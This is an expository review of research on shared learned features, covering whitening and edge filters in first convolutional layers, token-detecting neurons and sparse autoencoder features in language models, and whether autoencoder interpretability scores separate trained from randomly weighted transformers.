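Now suppose that the labels are uncorrelated with every component. With infinitely many images, b_i would be zero and the network would learn nothing. In any finite collection there are small accidental correlations, and their typical size is proportional to λ_i, because a component that varies more produces larger accidental products. Replacing b_i by λ_i gives the formula for the energy profile:

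e_i ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t] / λ_i.

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the images or the training procedure. One example uses η = 0.005 and three components with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, which represent slowly varying, intermediate and fine patterns.

| Variance λ² | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
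| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 10.00 |

After 100 steps, the sensitivity peaks at the intermediate component, as in real networks. By then, gradient descent has finished fitting the slow component, which needs only a small weight because the input varies so much there. It has hardly started fitting the fine component, where the input is too weak to produce a large gradient. With more steps, the peak moves towards finer patterns.

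In the limit, e_i is proportional to 1/λ_i. Each component's sensitivity then offsets its variance, so all components are equally strong in the output. This is called whitening, and it removes the correlation between neighbouring positions in the image. Real first layers whiten images only partially. Chowers and Weiss found a correlation of more than 0.5 between points 10 pixels apart in the raw images. Random filters left it almost unchanged, while trained filters reduced it to about 0.2. Perfect whitening would reduce it to zero.

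The formula fits real networks well, considering how simple the linear network is. Its correlation with the measured profiles was 0.90 for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, compared with 0.10 for untrained layers. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps t that fitted best, so the formula predicts a family of curves rather than a single curve. When they amplified one component in every patch of the training images, the trained networks' profiles changed as the formula predicted. This is better evidence than the correlations that the image statistics are the cause.

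*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proved that when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels random, the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights has the same principal directions as that of the data. The proof uses symmetry. Reversing the sign of one principal component leaves the statistics of Gaussian inputs unchanged, so it must also leave the statistics of the trained weights unchanged. This is possible only if the weights along that component are uncorrelated with the weights along every other. In the paper's experiments, the size of the weights first rose and then fell as the variance of the data increased, but the paper left open whether a formula could describe this curve. The formula above does so, rising roughly as ηtλ for small λ and falling roughly as 1/λ for large λ.

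### How far the labels can be ignored

The theorem assumes that labels are uncorrelated with the individual components. Chowers and Weiss checked this for CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes and found correlations close to zero. This seems plausible, since a patch of 3 × 3 pixels contains little information about whether the picture shows a dog or a lorry. But even correlations this small may matter, because accidental correlations across 50,000 images are only about 0.004, and a real correlation of 0.02 would be about five times as large. The formula would still hold if the real correlations were about equally strong for all components, which may be what happens in practice.

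The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the accidental part of b_i approaches its average size as the number of patches grows. In fact, the scatter around the average shrinks at the same rate as the average and stays at about 76% of it. For one set of labels, the linear network's profile would therefore be the formula multiplied by a different random factor for each component. The formula describes an average over many sets of labels. It may fit real networks because their filters learn different things, which averages out much of the scatter.

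Labels can shape the first layer when they depend on simple patterns. Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much of one component they contained, and cut the sorted list into ten equal classes. The correlation between the profiles learned from these labels and from random labels fell to around 0. The linear theory doesn't fully explain this. A label based on the size of a component, regardless of its sign, can be uncorrelated with the component itself, and then a linear network would learn the usual profile. Real networks can use such labels because they are nonlinear. So the condition under which labels don't matter is probably stricter for real networks than in the theorem.

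A different training signal can have a similar effect. *The Shape of Events* (2026) trained a ResNet-34 to imitate a model for data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. When the ResNet learned only from that model's output probabilities, its first-layer filters became unusually smooth, with a channel correlation of 0.747. When it also learned from class labels, the correlation was 0.544, close to that of a normally trained network.

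Networks trained on photographs also share this profile partly because gradient descent fits high-variance components first. The frozen-layer experiment shows that many first layers work about equally well, so a different method of searching for good weights would not be especially likely to find one with this profile.

### Why edges, and not just frequencies

Edge filters can have the same energy profile as many filters that look nothing like them. Suppose the K filters are the rows of a matrix W. Then e_i² = u_iᵀWᵀWu_i / K, so the profile depends on W only through WᵀW. For any rotation Q, each row of QW is a mixture of the original filters, but (QW)ᵀQW = WᵀW, so the profile stays the same.

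Bell and Sejnowski showed that whitening alone doesn't determine the filters, because any W for which WᵀW is the inverse of the patches' covariance matrix will whiten them. One solution consists of waves that extend across the whole patch, and another consists of single pixels with a contrasting surround. The edge filters found by ICA are close to a third solution. Chowers and Weiss's measure would give all three the same profile.

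Olshausen and Field made the same point with a calculation on images. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They kept the amplitudes typical of natural images and randomised the phases, which destroys the edges and leaves something like cloudy noise. The principal components of these images looked identical to those of natural scenes. The whitening formula depends only on the components and their variances, so it predicts the same energy profile whether a network is trained on natural images or on these images without edges.

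Chowers and Weiss have therefore explained why first layers share a sensitivity to certain frequencies, but not why they share edge filters. The shared frequency profile is a clear case of forced convergence, since the covariance of pixels can be computed without a model. Nearly all photographs have a similar covariance, with amplitudes roughly inversely proportional to frequency, which is presumably why networks trained on different collections share the profile. Edge filters are a less clear case, because they depend on how several pixels vary together, and finding them takes a small model such as ICA. But that model needs only one layer and no labels, so finding edge filters in a network still reveals very little about what the rest of it computes.

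In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) studied when edge filters form by measuring the excess kurtosis of first-layer outputs in three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution and large when most outputs are near zero and a few are extreme, as with an edge detector. It started near zero and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, rough Gabor filters appeared at the same time and became sharper during the rest of training. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that gradient descent finds edges for much the same reason as ICA does, because they are the most non-Gaussian directions in the patches. The paper doesn't explain how training a whole network on labels leads to these filters.

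In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026), simple networks learned from amplitudes before phases. One network learned to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. Early in training, it did as well on patches with phases swapped between the two classes as on the originals, so it must have been relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, which means it had begun to use phases, which contain the image's edges.

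The amplitudes also help networks learn the phases. Setting all amplitudes to the same value made learning start much later, both in small networks and in a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Giving both classes the same realistic amplitudes made learning fast again, even though the amplitudes then contained no information about the class. For a simple model with flat amplitudes, Ricci, Merger and Goldt prove that gradient descent needs on the order of N³ examples to find a pattern in the phases of N-pixel inputs. They conjecture that with realistic amplitudes the number grows only slightly faster than N. Networks therefore seem to learn edges both because photographs contain them and because the covariance of photographs makes them easier to find.

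It is unclear whether a network trained by gradient descent learns edge filters without meaningful labels. Chowers and Weiss compared only energy profiles in their random-label experiment, so it can't settle this. A further experiment could train networks with large first-layer filters on random labels and measure the kurtosis of the filters' outputs, both for ordinary photographs and for photographs with randomised phases.

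### Filling in the first layer before training

If image statistics largely determine the first layer, researchers should be able to compute much of it before training. Maennel and colleagues tried this with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They drew the starting filters at random from a distribution whose covariance matched that of filters trained on random labels. This gave the network almost the same head start as training it on random labels first. They then built starting weights from the principal components of each layer's input, without labels. After 100 training steps, test accuracy was 31% from an ordinary random start, 33% with one layer built this way and 40% with three. After 1,000 steps the advantage had shrunk to 3 points, 56% against 53%.

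*Pre-Warm* (Martnishn, 2026) compared several ways of initialising the first layer of a small network. Half of the layer's 32 filters started as raw image patches, principal components of patches, or the centres of clusters of similar patches (k-means), and the other half started at random. Each version ran with eight random seeds on five image collections. The figures below are changes in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary random start. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

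| Collection | Raw patches | Principal components | Cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.21 | +0.98 | +0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.08 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| SVHN | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| MNIST | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Principal components helped on the two CIFAR collections, and cluster centres helped on house numbers. Only these three results remain significant after correcting for fifteen comparisons. Copying raw patches did little, so the filters need to summarise the patches rather than just contain some image content.

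The largest gain was under 1 point, and in ResNet-20, a deeper network, all three methods did worse than an ordinary random start. This fits the frozen-layer result, since if a network can do well with random first-layer filters, better ones can't improve it much. Martnishn compares only accuracy and doesn't report whether networks that start with different filters end up with similar ones.

### Similar filters in deeper layers

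Filter shapes also recur beyond the first layer. In depthwise-separable networks, each spatial filter works on a single channel (the map of one feature's activity across the image), and a separate step mixes the channels. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on earlier findings that the same eight filter shapes recur at every depth of these networks, across architectures and kinds of training image. Several of the shapes approximate derivatives, which measure how quickly a channel's values change from one position to the next. Networks with idealised mathematical versions of the filters performed almost as well as those with the learned ones.

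Shared filters in deeper layers are more striking than shared filters in the first, because deeper layers don't read pixels directly. But a derivative filter can act on any channel. It finds edges when applied to brightness, and the places where fur begins or ends when applied to a channel that detects fur. Two networks could therefore use the same eight filters in every layer and still have quite different features, since what a channel represents depends on how the network mixes the channels before it.

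## How many shared language-model features only report the current token?

A token-identity feature, such as the "bank" detector, fires whenever a particular token appears, whatever the context. It is the closest thing a language model has to an edge filter. By one estimate, 35 to 45% of the features in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small are of this kind, but only 0.12% meet a much stricter definition. Most of the gap comes from what each method counts as reporting a token, and the looser figure is probably more useful for comparing models.

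### Why so many features follow tokens

Much of each token's embedding seems to remain in the residual stream. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) ran GPT-2 small on whole texts and again on only the last few tokens, then compared the internal vectors at the final position. The last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full-text vectors well, even in late layers.

They also compared the residual stream at the end of a prompt with the stream each vocabulary token produces on its own. In every model and layer they tried, the nearest match was the prompt's own last token, or a variant that differed only in capitals or spacing, more than 20% of the time. Gemma 2B, one of the models, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so chance would give almost no matches. This is stronger evidence than the first test, because residual vectors within one model tend to share a large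 common component that makes any two of them look similar.

SAE training favours common tokens because it minimises the average error over ordinary text. If a token makes up a fraction p of the text and adds a vector of length ℓ to the activations, a dictionary without that vector has about pℓ² of extra error. A pattern that occurs at one position in a million would need a vector 100 times as long to matter as much as a token that occurs at one position in a hundred. Dooms and Wilhelm found that many short runs of tokens are over a million times more common in web text than an arbitrary run. As expected, the SAEs they examined reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer active features.

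The sparsity penalty adds its own bias. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) works it out for an idealised case. Suppose the activations for texts containing step-by-step reasoning have two components. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", which adds a vector of length 1 in a single direction. The other is everything else about the reasoning, which also has length 1 on average but varies from text to text across 100 directions, so it contributes only about 0.1 to each.

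If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the penalty λ‖z‖₁ moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to exactly zero. With λ = 0.6, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7, while nearly all the other coordinates are below 0.3 and become zero. The paper's theorem bounds the share of their squared length that survives by √(2/π) e^(−u²/2)/u, where u is the threshold divided by the typical coordinate. Here u = 3, so less than 0.3% survives. The code therefore keeps the word but almost none of the reasoning, although the two components were equally strong. This calculation ignores how training arrives at the dictionary, so it shows only that such a bias is possible.

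### Neurons that five models share

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for shared neurons in conditions that should make them easy to find. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium with the same design, tokenizer and training data, which differed only in their random starts. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and computed the correlation between every neuron in one copy and every neuron in the others. Their score for neuron i is its excess correlation,

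E_i = (1/|M|) Σ_m [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ̄(i, j)].

M is the set of the other four models. The first term is the correlation between neuron i and its best match in model m. The second term is the same quantity after a random rotation of each layer in model m, which replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. They found that 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small and has less than a third of its proportion of universal neurons, so size can't fully explain the differences.

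Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to find out what the universal neurons respond to, such as whether a token is in capitals or contains a digit, and measured how much of a neuron's variance each test explained. The most common family was unigram neurons, which fire almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. These are mostly in the first two layers, and many have near-duplicates. Some respond differently to "on" as a whole word and "on" at the start of a longer word. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses these neurons to build an "extended" embedding that holds more information than the original.

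Alphabet neurons are unigram neurons that fire most strongly on a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal alphabet neuron. Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma, and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons, mostly in the first three layers, respond to how far into the text a token is. Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or verb forms and occur at all depths. Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical text, places in Japan, or non-English text.

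The unigram, alphabet and position families are clearly near-input features. A previous-token neuron needs slightly more computation, because an attention head has to copy information from one position back. Syntax neurons are harder to classify, because the token "walked" shows its tense but "put" doesn't. A neuron for places in Japan might do little more than match a list of names, while a neuron for medical text has to gather evidence from other words, though a rough count of medical terms could be enough. So only part of the syntactic and semantic families is a good candidate for shared computation. Gurnee and colleagues describe the families qualitatively, so it is hard to say how large that part is.

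### What the rotated baseline removes

The rotation tests whether individual neurons matter. If two networks held the same information but spread it over their neurons in arbitrary ways, a random mixture of neurons would match neuron i about as well as any real neuron does, and the excess correlation would be near zero.

A neuron that only detects a token passes this test easily. Suppose neuron i fires only on "bank", and another model has one neuron that does the same. Their correlation is 1. After the other model's layer is rotated, each of its 4,096 outputs is a mixture of all the original neurons, including the "bank" neuron. If the layer's neurons are uncorrelated and equally variable, neuron i's correlation with a typical mixture is about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and its correlation with the best of the 4,096 mixtures is about 0.06. Subtracting this from 1 leaves an excess correlation of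 about 0.94. Both versions of the layer receive the same text, so the subtraction removes almost none of the similarity due to token identity. Removing that similarity would require a different baseline that separates what the token explains from what the context adds.

Universal neurons also have unusually skewed and heavy-tailed activations, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as a sign that each neuron responds to one specific thing. Token detectors have such activations too. A neuron that fires only on a token that makes up one in a thousand tokens has a kurtosis of about 1,000, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Kurtosis can help to find neurons that are easy to interpret, but it is a poor measure of how much computation they involve.

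Some of the paper's other evidence is less open to this objection because it compares weights without using any text. Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers raise or lower the probability of a set of next tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise probabilities become more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that lower probabilities outnumber them at the very end. Shared test documents can't produce this pattern, though the models' shared vocabulary and training text might contribute to it.

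Gurnee and colleagues also found a last-layer neuron with large weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model ranks highest. When they increased its activation, the final normalisation step shrank the differences between token scores and made the prediction less certain. They found a similar neuron in GPT-2 small. Neurons like these don't indicate the input token, and they are better evidence of convergence than matching unigram neurons. But they are few, and these examples come from one copy of each model.

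### How much of a dictionary is tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm give the most direct estimate for SAEs. They found that between 35% and 45% of the features in the GPT-2 small set reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Of the first 21 features they list at layer 8, nine fire on one token, such as "told" or "example", and four fire on a small group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Three more fire on pairs, including "s" after a number, as in "20s". The sample is small, but 13 of the 21 features fire on a single token or a small group, which is a high share for a layer two thirds of the way through the network.

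As with CKA, features that only report the current token can inflate comparisons between models. If 40% of the features in one dictionary are such token detectors and match features in the other model at 0.95, while the rest match at 0.2, the average match is 0.5.

Dooms and Wilhelm propose giving the SAE a separate path for the token, so that its features don't have to represent it. The reconstruction becomes

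h ≈ Dz + b + T(t),

where b is a constant vector and T(t) is a vector that the SAE looks up for the current token t. Each entry in this table starts as the activation that the model produces for the token on its own, and training then adjusts it. The table plays no part in computing z.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features fired strongly on any single token. The table also helped in the larger Pythia-1.4B. Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raises a model's prediction error, and the table cut this rise by 41% at layer 12, 32% at layer 16 and 22% at layer 20. This decline fits the idea that token identity accounts for less of the stream in later layers, although these SAEs were trained only briefly.

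The remaining features also seemed more complex. In a blind rating from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one type of SAE and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another. Dooms and Wilhelm rated only 20 features per SAE and call the result preliminary. A score of 3 is also far from deep meaning. When they sorted the first 25 features of one tokenized SAE, only one followed the overall theme of a text (movie storylines). Many of the others were n-gram features, which a lookup table for single tokens can't absorb. For example, one fires on units like "feet" or "degrees" after a number.

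### The strict count

Some researchers have counted only features for a single vocabulary item. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined 3.5 million SAE features from five models and found that single-token features concentrate in layer 0. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.9 million features from six models.

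Cho and colleagues count a feature as reporting only the current token if it meets three criteria. At least 60% of the 20 tokens on which it is most active must be the same token, ignoring capitalization. That token must be a complete word, and the second-highest activation must be at least 30% below the highest. In GPT-2 small, 364 features meet all three criteria. The paper reports this as 1.48%, dividing by the number of features in one layer. Dividing by the number in all twelve layers gives 0.12%.

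The gap requirement seems to exclude some of the clearest cases. A feature that responds equally strongly to every "bank" would fail because there is no gap between its two highest activations. The complete-word rule excludes even more features, since 4,227 pass without it.

Layer 0 contains 91% of the 364 features that meet the strict definition, but they make up only 1.35% of the features at that layer. The SAEs in this set read the residual stream before each layer, so at layer 0 they receive only the token's embedding and a vector for its position. Every feature there must be a function of those two inputs, so the strict count is a lower bound on token-identity features, and probably a very low one. Because the SAEs read the stream before each layer, the sharp change Cho and colleagues found between layers 0 and 1 is the difference between the raw embedding and the output of the first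 layer.

The count also depends heavily on the SAE. Both papers found about 46 times as many single-token features in Google's SAEs for Gemma as in LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama. But Cho and colleagues attribute the near-zero count for Llama to a conversion step that alters the activations in those SAEs. When they looked instead for features whose directions line up with a token's embedding, they found 2,872 in Llama-3.1-8B.

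GPT-2's single-token features and Gemma's had no words in common, though 24% of GPT-2's had a counterpart in Gemma with a similar description. The lack of overlap is only weak evidence against forced convergence. If the vocabulary forces features on every model, the same words should appear in both lists, but the filter is so strict that each list is a small and fairly arbitrary selection from the tokens a model detects.

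A feature can also respond to one token only in some contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes several features that fire only on apostrophes, one of them in words like "we'll" and another in words like "don't". *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 features for "the" in one layer of a public SAE. Such a feature carries some information about context, even if its top examples all show the same word. The apostrophe features depend only on the apostrophe and the token next to it, so they are n-gram features. Some of the 15 features for "the" might depend on more context than that, and a researcher who discarded them for firing on one word could lose something the models had learned.

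### Features with more ambitious labels

A feature with a more abstract label can also be a token detector. Ma and colleagues tested features that appear to represent reasoning, choosing the 100 in each SAE whose activity differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that activate it most strongly into ordinary text, for example by putting three at the start.

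In Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek model, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active when Ma and colleagues inserted tokens. This range includes small effects, and it is somewhat inflated because they counted each feature by its best result over several ways of inserting tokens. Large effects occurred in 23% to 66% of features. In the older Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% responded, mostly weakly. Similarly, for 30% to 78% of the selected features in the main experiments, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the total activation.

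Ma and colleagues tested the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens in another way. They had a language model write ordinary text that would activate these features and paraphrase reasoning text so that it would no longer activate them. None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments passed. This standard may be too demanding, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and it is unclear whether any feature would pass. The insertion results are more convincing. Two models that both have a "reasoning feature" may share only a detector for "wait" or "let's".

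The models may still share something deeper that their SAEs fail to pick up. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B in the usual way, token by token, and also on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In a blinded test of 1,000 randomly chosen features, 17.2% of the token-level features and 34.8% of the passage-level ones represented a concept that no surface rule could explain. (The rest aren't all token detectors, since features with no clear meaning also fail.)

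They then looked for passages in which a writer abandons one plan and tries another, after removing giveaway words such as "wait". The token-level SAEs detected under 5% of these passages, while the SAE trained to reconstruct passage averages detected 66%. The model's activations therefore did contain the information. A comparison between models based on token-level SAEs could both exaggerate forced convergence and miss real convergence.

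### Shared words and shared meanings

The current token also influences the activations of whole layers. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how similar a model's neuron activations are for four kinds of word pairs in different sentences: the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, two synonyms, and two unrelated words. They tested 407 nouns and verbs in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, activations were more similar on average for the same word in different senses, such as "bank", than for two synonyms. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

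They summarise each layer with the ratio

R = (same word, different sense − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words).

If sharing a word adds F to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds M, and the two effects are additive, as they roughly are in the data, then R = (F − M)/(F + M), so F/M = (1 + R)/(1 − R). In GPT-2, R falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last. A shared word therefore adds about 6.5 times as much similarity as a shared meaning in the first layer, and still 1.8 times as much in the last.

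Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect isn't simply inherited from the embeddings, because R is higher in the first layer than in the raw embeddings in all the left-to-right models they compared. In GPT-2, however, R rises only from 0.713 to 0.735 in the first layer, then falls to 0.629 in the second. In BERT and ELECTRA, which process text in both directions, R is below the embedding value from the first layer on. The simplest reading is that the embedding supplies the word's identity and later layers gradually dilute it. The first layer adds a little in some models, most clearly in LLaMA-2-13B (from 0.815 to 0.911), perhaps through unigram neurons.

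They also report that 18% to 36% of the SAE features active on ambiguous words respond about equally to both senses, and that a dictionary four times as large gives nearly the same result. They interpret these as features for the word's form, but that can't be true of all of them. Their main example carries very little information about which word is present, because it fires on 47.5% of all inputs and responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance".

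### Whether token features matter

Token features may still be worth finding if a model can't work without them, and there is fairly good evidence that they are important. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the excess-correlation method to five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. This is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found, probably in part because a neuron had to match only one other model, rather than four on average.

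Nandan and colleagues then set the output of the universal neurons to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, and by far the largest effect came from the first layer, possibly in part because it has more universal neurons to remove. They also write that zeroing all the non-universal neurons made almost no difference. That would mean GPT-2 small works nearly normally with about 94% of its MLP neurons switched off, which is very hard to believe. They may have zeroed a smaller control group instead. The finding about the first layer doesn't depend on that comparison.

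Cho and colleagues removed single-token features one at a time. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one SAE set, this lowered the model's score for the token more than removing other features of similar strength did. Removing features in early layers mainly disrupted the layers that followed, while removing those in late layers changed the output directly. The effect again varied with the SAE. In LlamaScope, the token stayed close to its original rank for 96% to 98% of features, perhaps because other features represented the same token.

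These experiments show that token features are important, but that doesn't make their convergence informative. Setting the embedding to zero would do far more damage than any of these experiments, because the model would have no information about its input tokens. That damage wouldn't be evidence that two language models had discovered the same algorithm. The first layer's unigram neurons extend the embedding, so we should expect removing them to have a large effect whether or not the models have anything else in common.

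Neurons that use context can also have little effect on the output. Ait Hou and Hwa found neurons that distinguish the senses of a word, which requires information from the context. Removing about 50 of them changed GPT-2's predictions only slightly, though three to five times as much as removing the same number of neurons that don't distinguish senses. If two separately trained models had matching neurons of this kind, that would be better evidence for universality than a match between neurons that respond to "bank" whatever its sense, even though the "bank" neurons may affect the output more.

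## Can feature-finding tools tell a trained model from an untrained one?

SAEs find token features even in transformers with random weights, so untrained models are a useful check on the scores researchers use to judge SAEs. In larger models, SAEs get about as good a result on the usual scores whether or not the model has been trained, so a high score there isn't evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Some less common measurements do separate trained from untrained models, and they give a better idea of what training adds.

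### Five versions of one model

Heap and colleagues ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their SAEs had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and kept only the 32 most active features at each position. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Trained |
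| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, fixed for each token |
| Initial | As before training | As before training |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

Each SAE was scored on a sample of 100 features. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, wrote a short explanation of each feature from the texts on which the feature was most active. In a test called fuzzing, the same model was then given passages with some tokens marked, either tokens on which the feature fires or other tokens, and had to use the explanation to judge which passages were marked correctly. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

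In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations about equally well. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the experiment on Pythia-70M. Its SAEs explained an average of 75% of the variance for the trained model and 71% for one with random weights and trained embeddings.

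Only the control gives "bank" a different vector each time it occurs. Its activations are unrelated to the text, so no description of the text can predict when a feature fires, even though the weights are trained. In the randomised versions the weights are useless, but "bank" always starts from the same vector, which the residual stream carries upwards. The fuzzing score therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the activations still identify the token. Token detectors are also the easiest features to explain, so a dictionary made up entirely of them should score almost perfectly.

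The examples in the paper fit this account. In a fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, one feature in layer 4 fires on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in "Christian leaders". Another, in layer 20, fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In a version that keeps the trained embeddings, a feature in layer 28 fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

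The fuzzing score can also fail to reveal a poor SAE. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only twice as many features as dimensions and four features active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their interpretability scores stayed about the same. The score did fall sharply in later layers, however, when they trained the SAEs on only a million tokens.

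In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues speculate that scores rise with model size because larger SAEs have more specific features. But making the dictionary eight times as large on Pythia-160M changed little, which counts against this explanation. The width of the model may matter more. Among 50,000 random vectors, the one closest to the vector for "bank" has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.19 in 512 dimensions, the width of Pythia-70M, but only about 0.07 in the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B. A "bank" detector in the wider model will therefore respond less to other tokens.

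### How many tokens a feature fires on

Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract features than random ones, and they used token-distribution entropy as a rough measure of this. Take the texts on which a feature is most active, and let p_v be the share of its total activation that falls on token v. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0. If its activation is spread evenly over two tokens, the entropy is 0.69, and over 20 tokens it is 3.0.

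Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, so features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. It was generally lower in the randomised models and didn't rise in the same way. This is the clearest difference between trained and untrained models in the study, and we should expect it if random layers pass token identity along without building new features from it.

Entropy is hard to interpret by itself, because the control had the highest entropy. Its features fire on many tokens only because they are unrelated to the tokens. Entropy is easier to interpret alongside the fuzzing score. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, explanations scored worse for features that fired on more tokens. The trained model also had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. An SAE on an untrained model produces few if any such features, but averaging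 scores over all features hides the difference.

Entropy also misses some features that use context. A feature that fires on "bank" only when it means a riverbank has an entropy of 0, the same as one that fires on every "bank". A feature can also depend on context without being very abstract. Heap and colleagues show a feature from layer 8 of the trained model that Llama explained as economic concepts, development and business. In all three example texts, it fires on "Development" immediately after "Economic", so it could be an n-gram feature.

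### Does a random network preserve sparse structure or create it?

An SAE works well when a few directions are enough to describe each activation vector. Heap and colleagues suggest that this may hold in an untrained network because the input already has sparse structure that random layers preserve, or because random layers strengthen or even create that structure.

The case for preservation takes one line of algebra. Suppose each input x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, plus some noise ε, so that x = Dz + ε with most entries of z close to zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

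Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The coefficients z are unchanged, and so just as sparse. Only the dictionary has changed, from D to WD, and an SAE can learn the new one. Nonlinear layers don't obey this formula, so Heap and colleagues tried an example. They squeezed three sparse features into two dimensions, where the data points formed arms along the three directions, and passed the points through a small random network with ReLU. Afterwards the arms were still visible and had fewer points between them, so the random network seemed to have made the structure slightly clearer.

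One experiment tested whether random networks can create sparse structure. It used data generated from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Both were passed through a random network. At the input, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) needed far fewer active features to describe the structured data than the noise. At the output, the structured data had only a slight advantage, because the random network had made even the noise look sparse.

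Heap and colleagues leave open which cause matters more in transformers, but their results with the control suggest that the answer depends on the score. Sparse structure created from noise might help an SAE reconstruct activations, but it can't make features interpretable, because those features have no connection to the text. The interpretability scores therefore require the network to preserve at least some information about the tokens, though it can also make the structure in that information clearer.

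The information it preserves can be very simple. If the vector at a position is just the current token's embedding, then z has a single nonzero entry, for that token, and D is the list of embeddings. This holds even if the embeddings have no structure of their own, which would explain why randomising them as well made so little difference to the scores.

### Tests on which training makes a difference

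Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which training did matter. Bricken and colleagues found in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that automatic interpretability scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This fits the larger gap Heap and colleagues found in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better when the transformer was trained.

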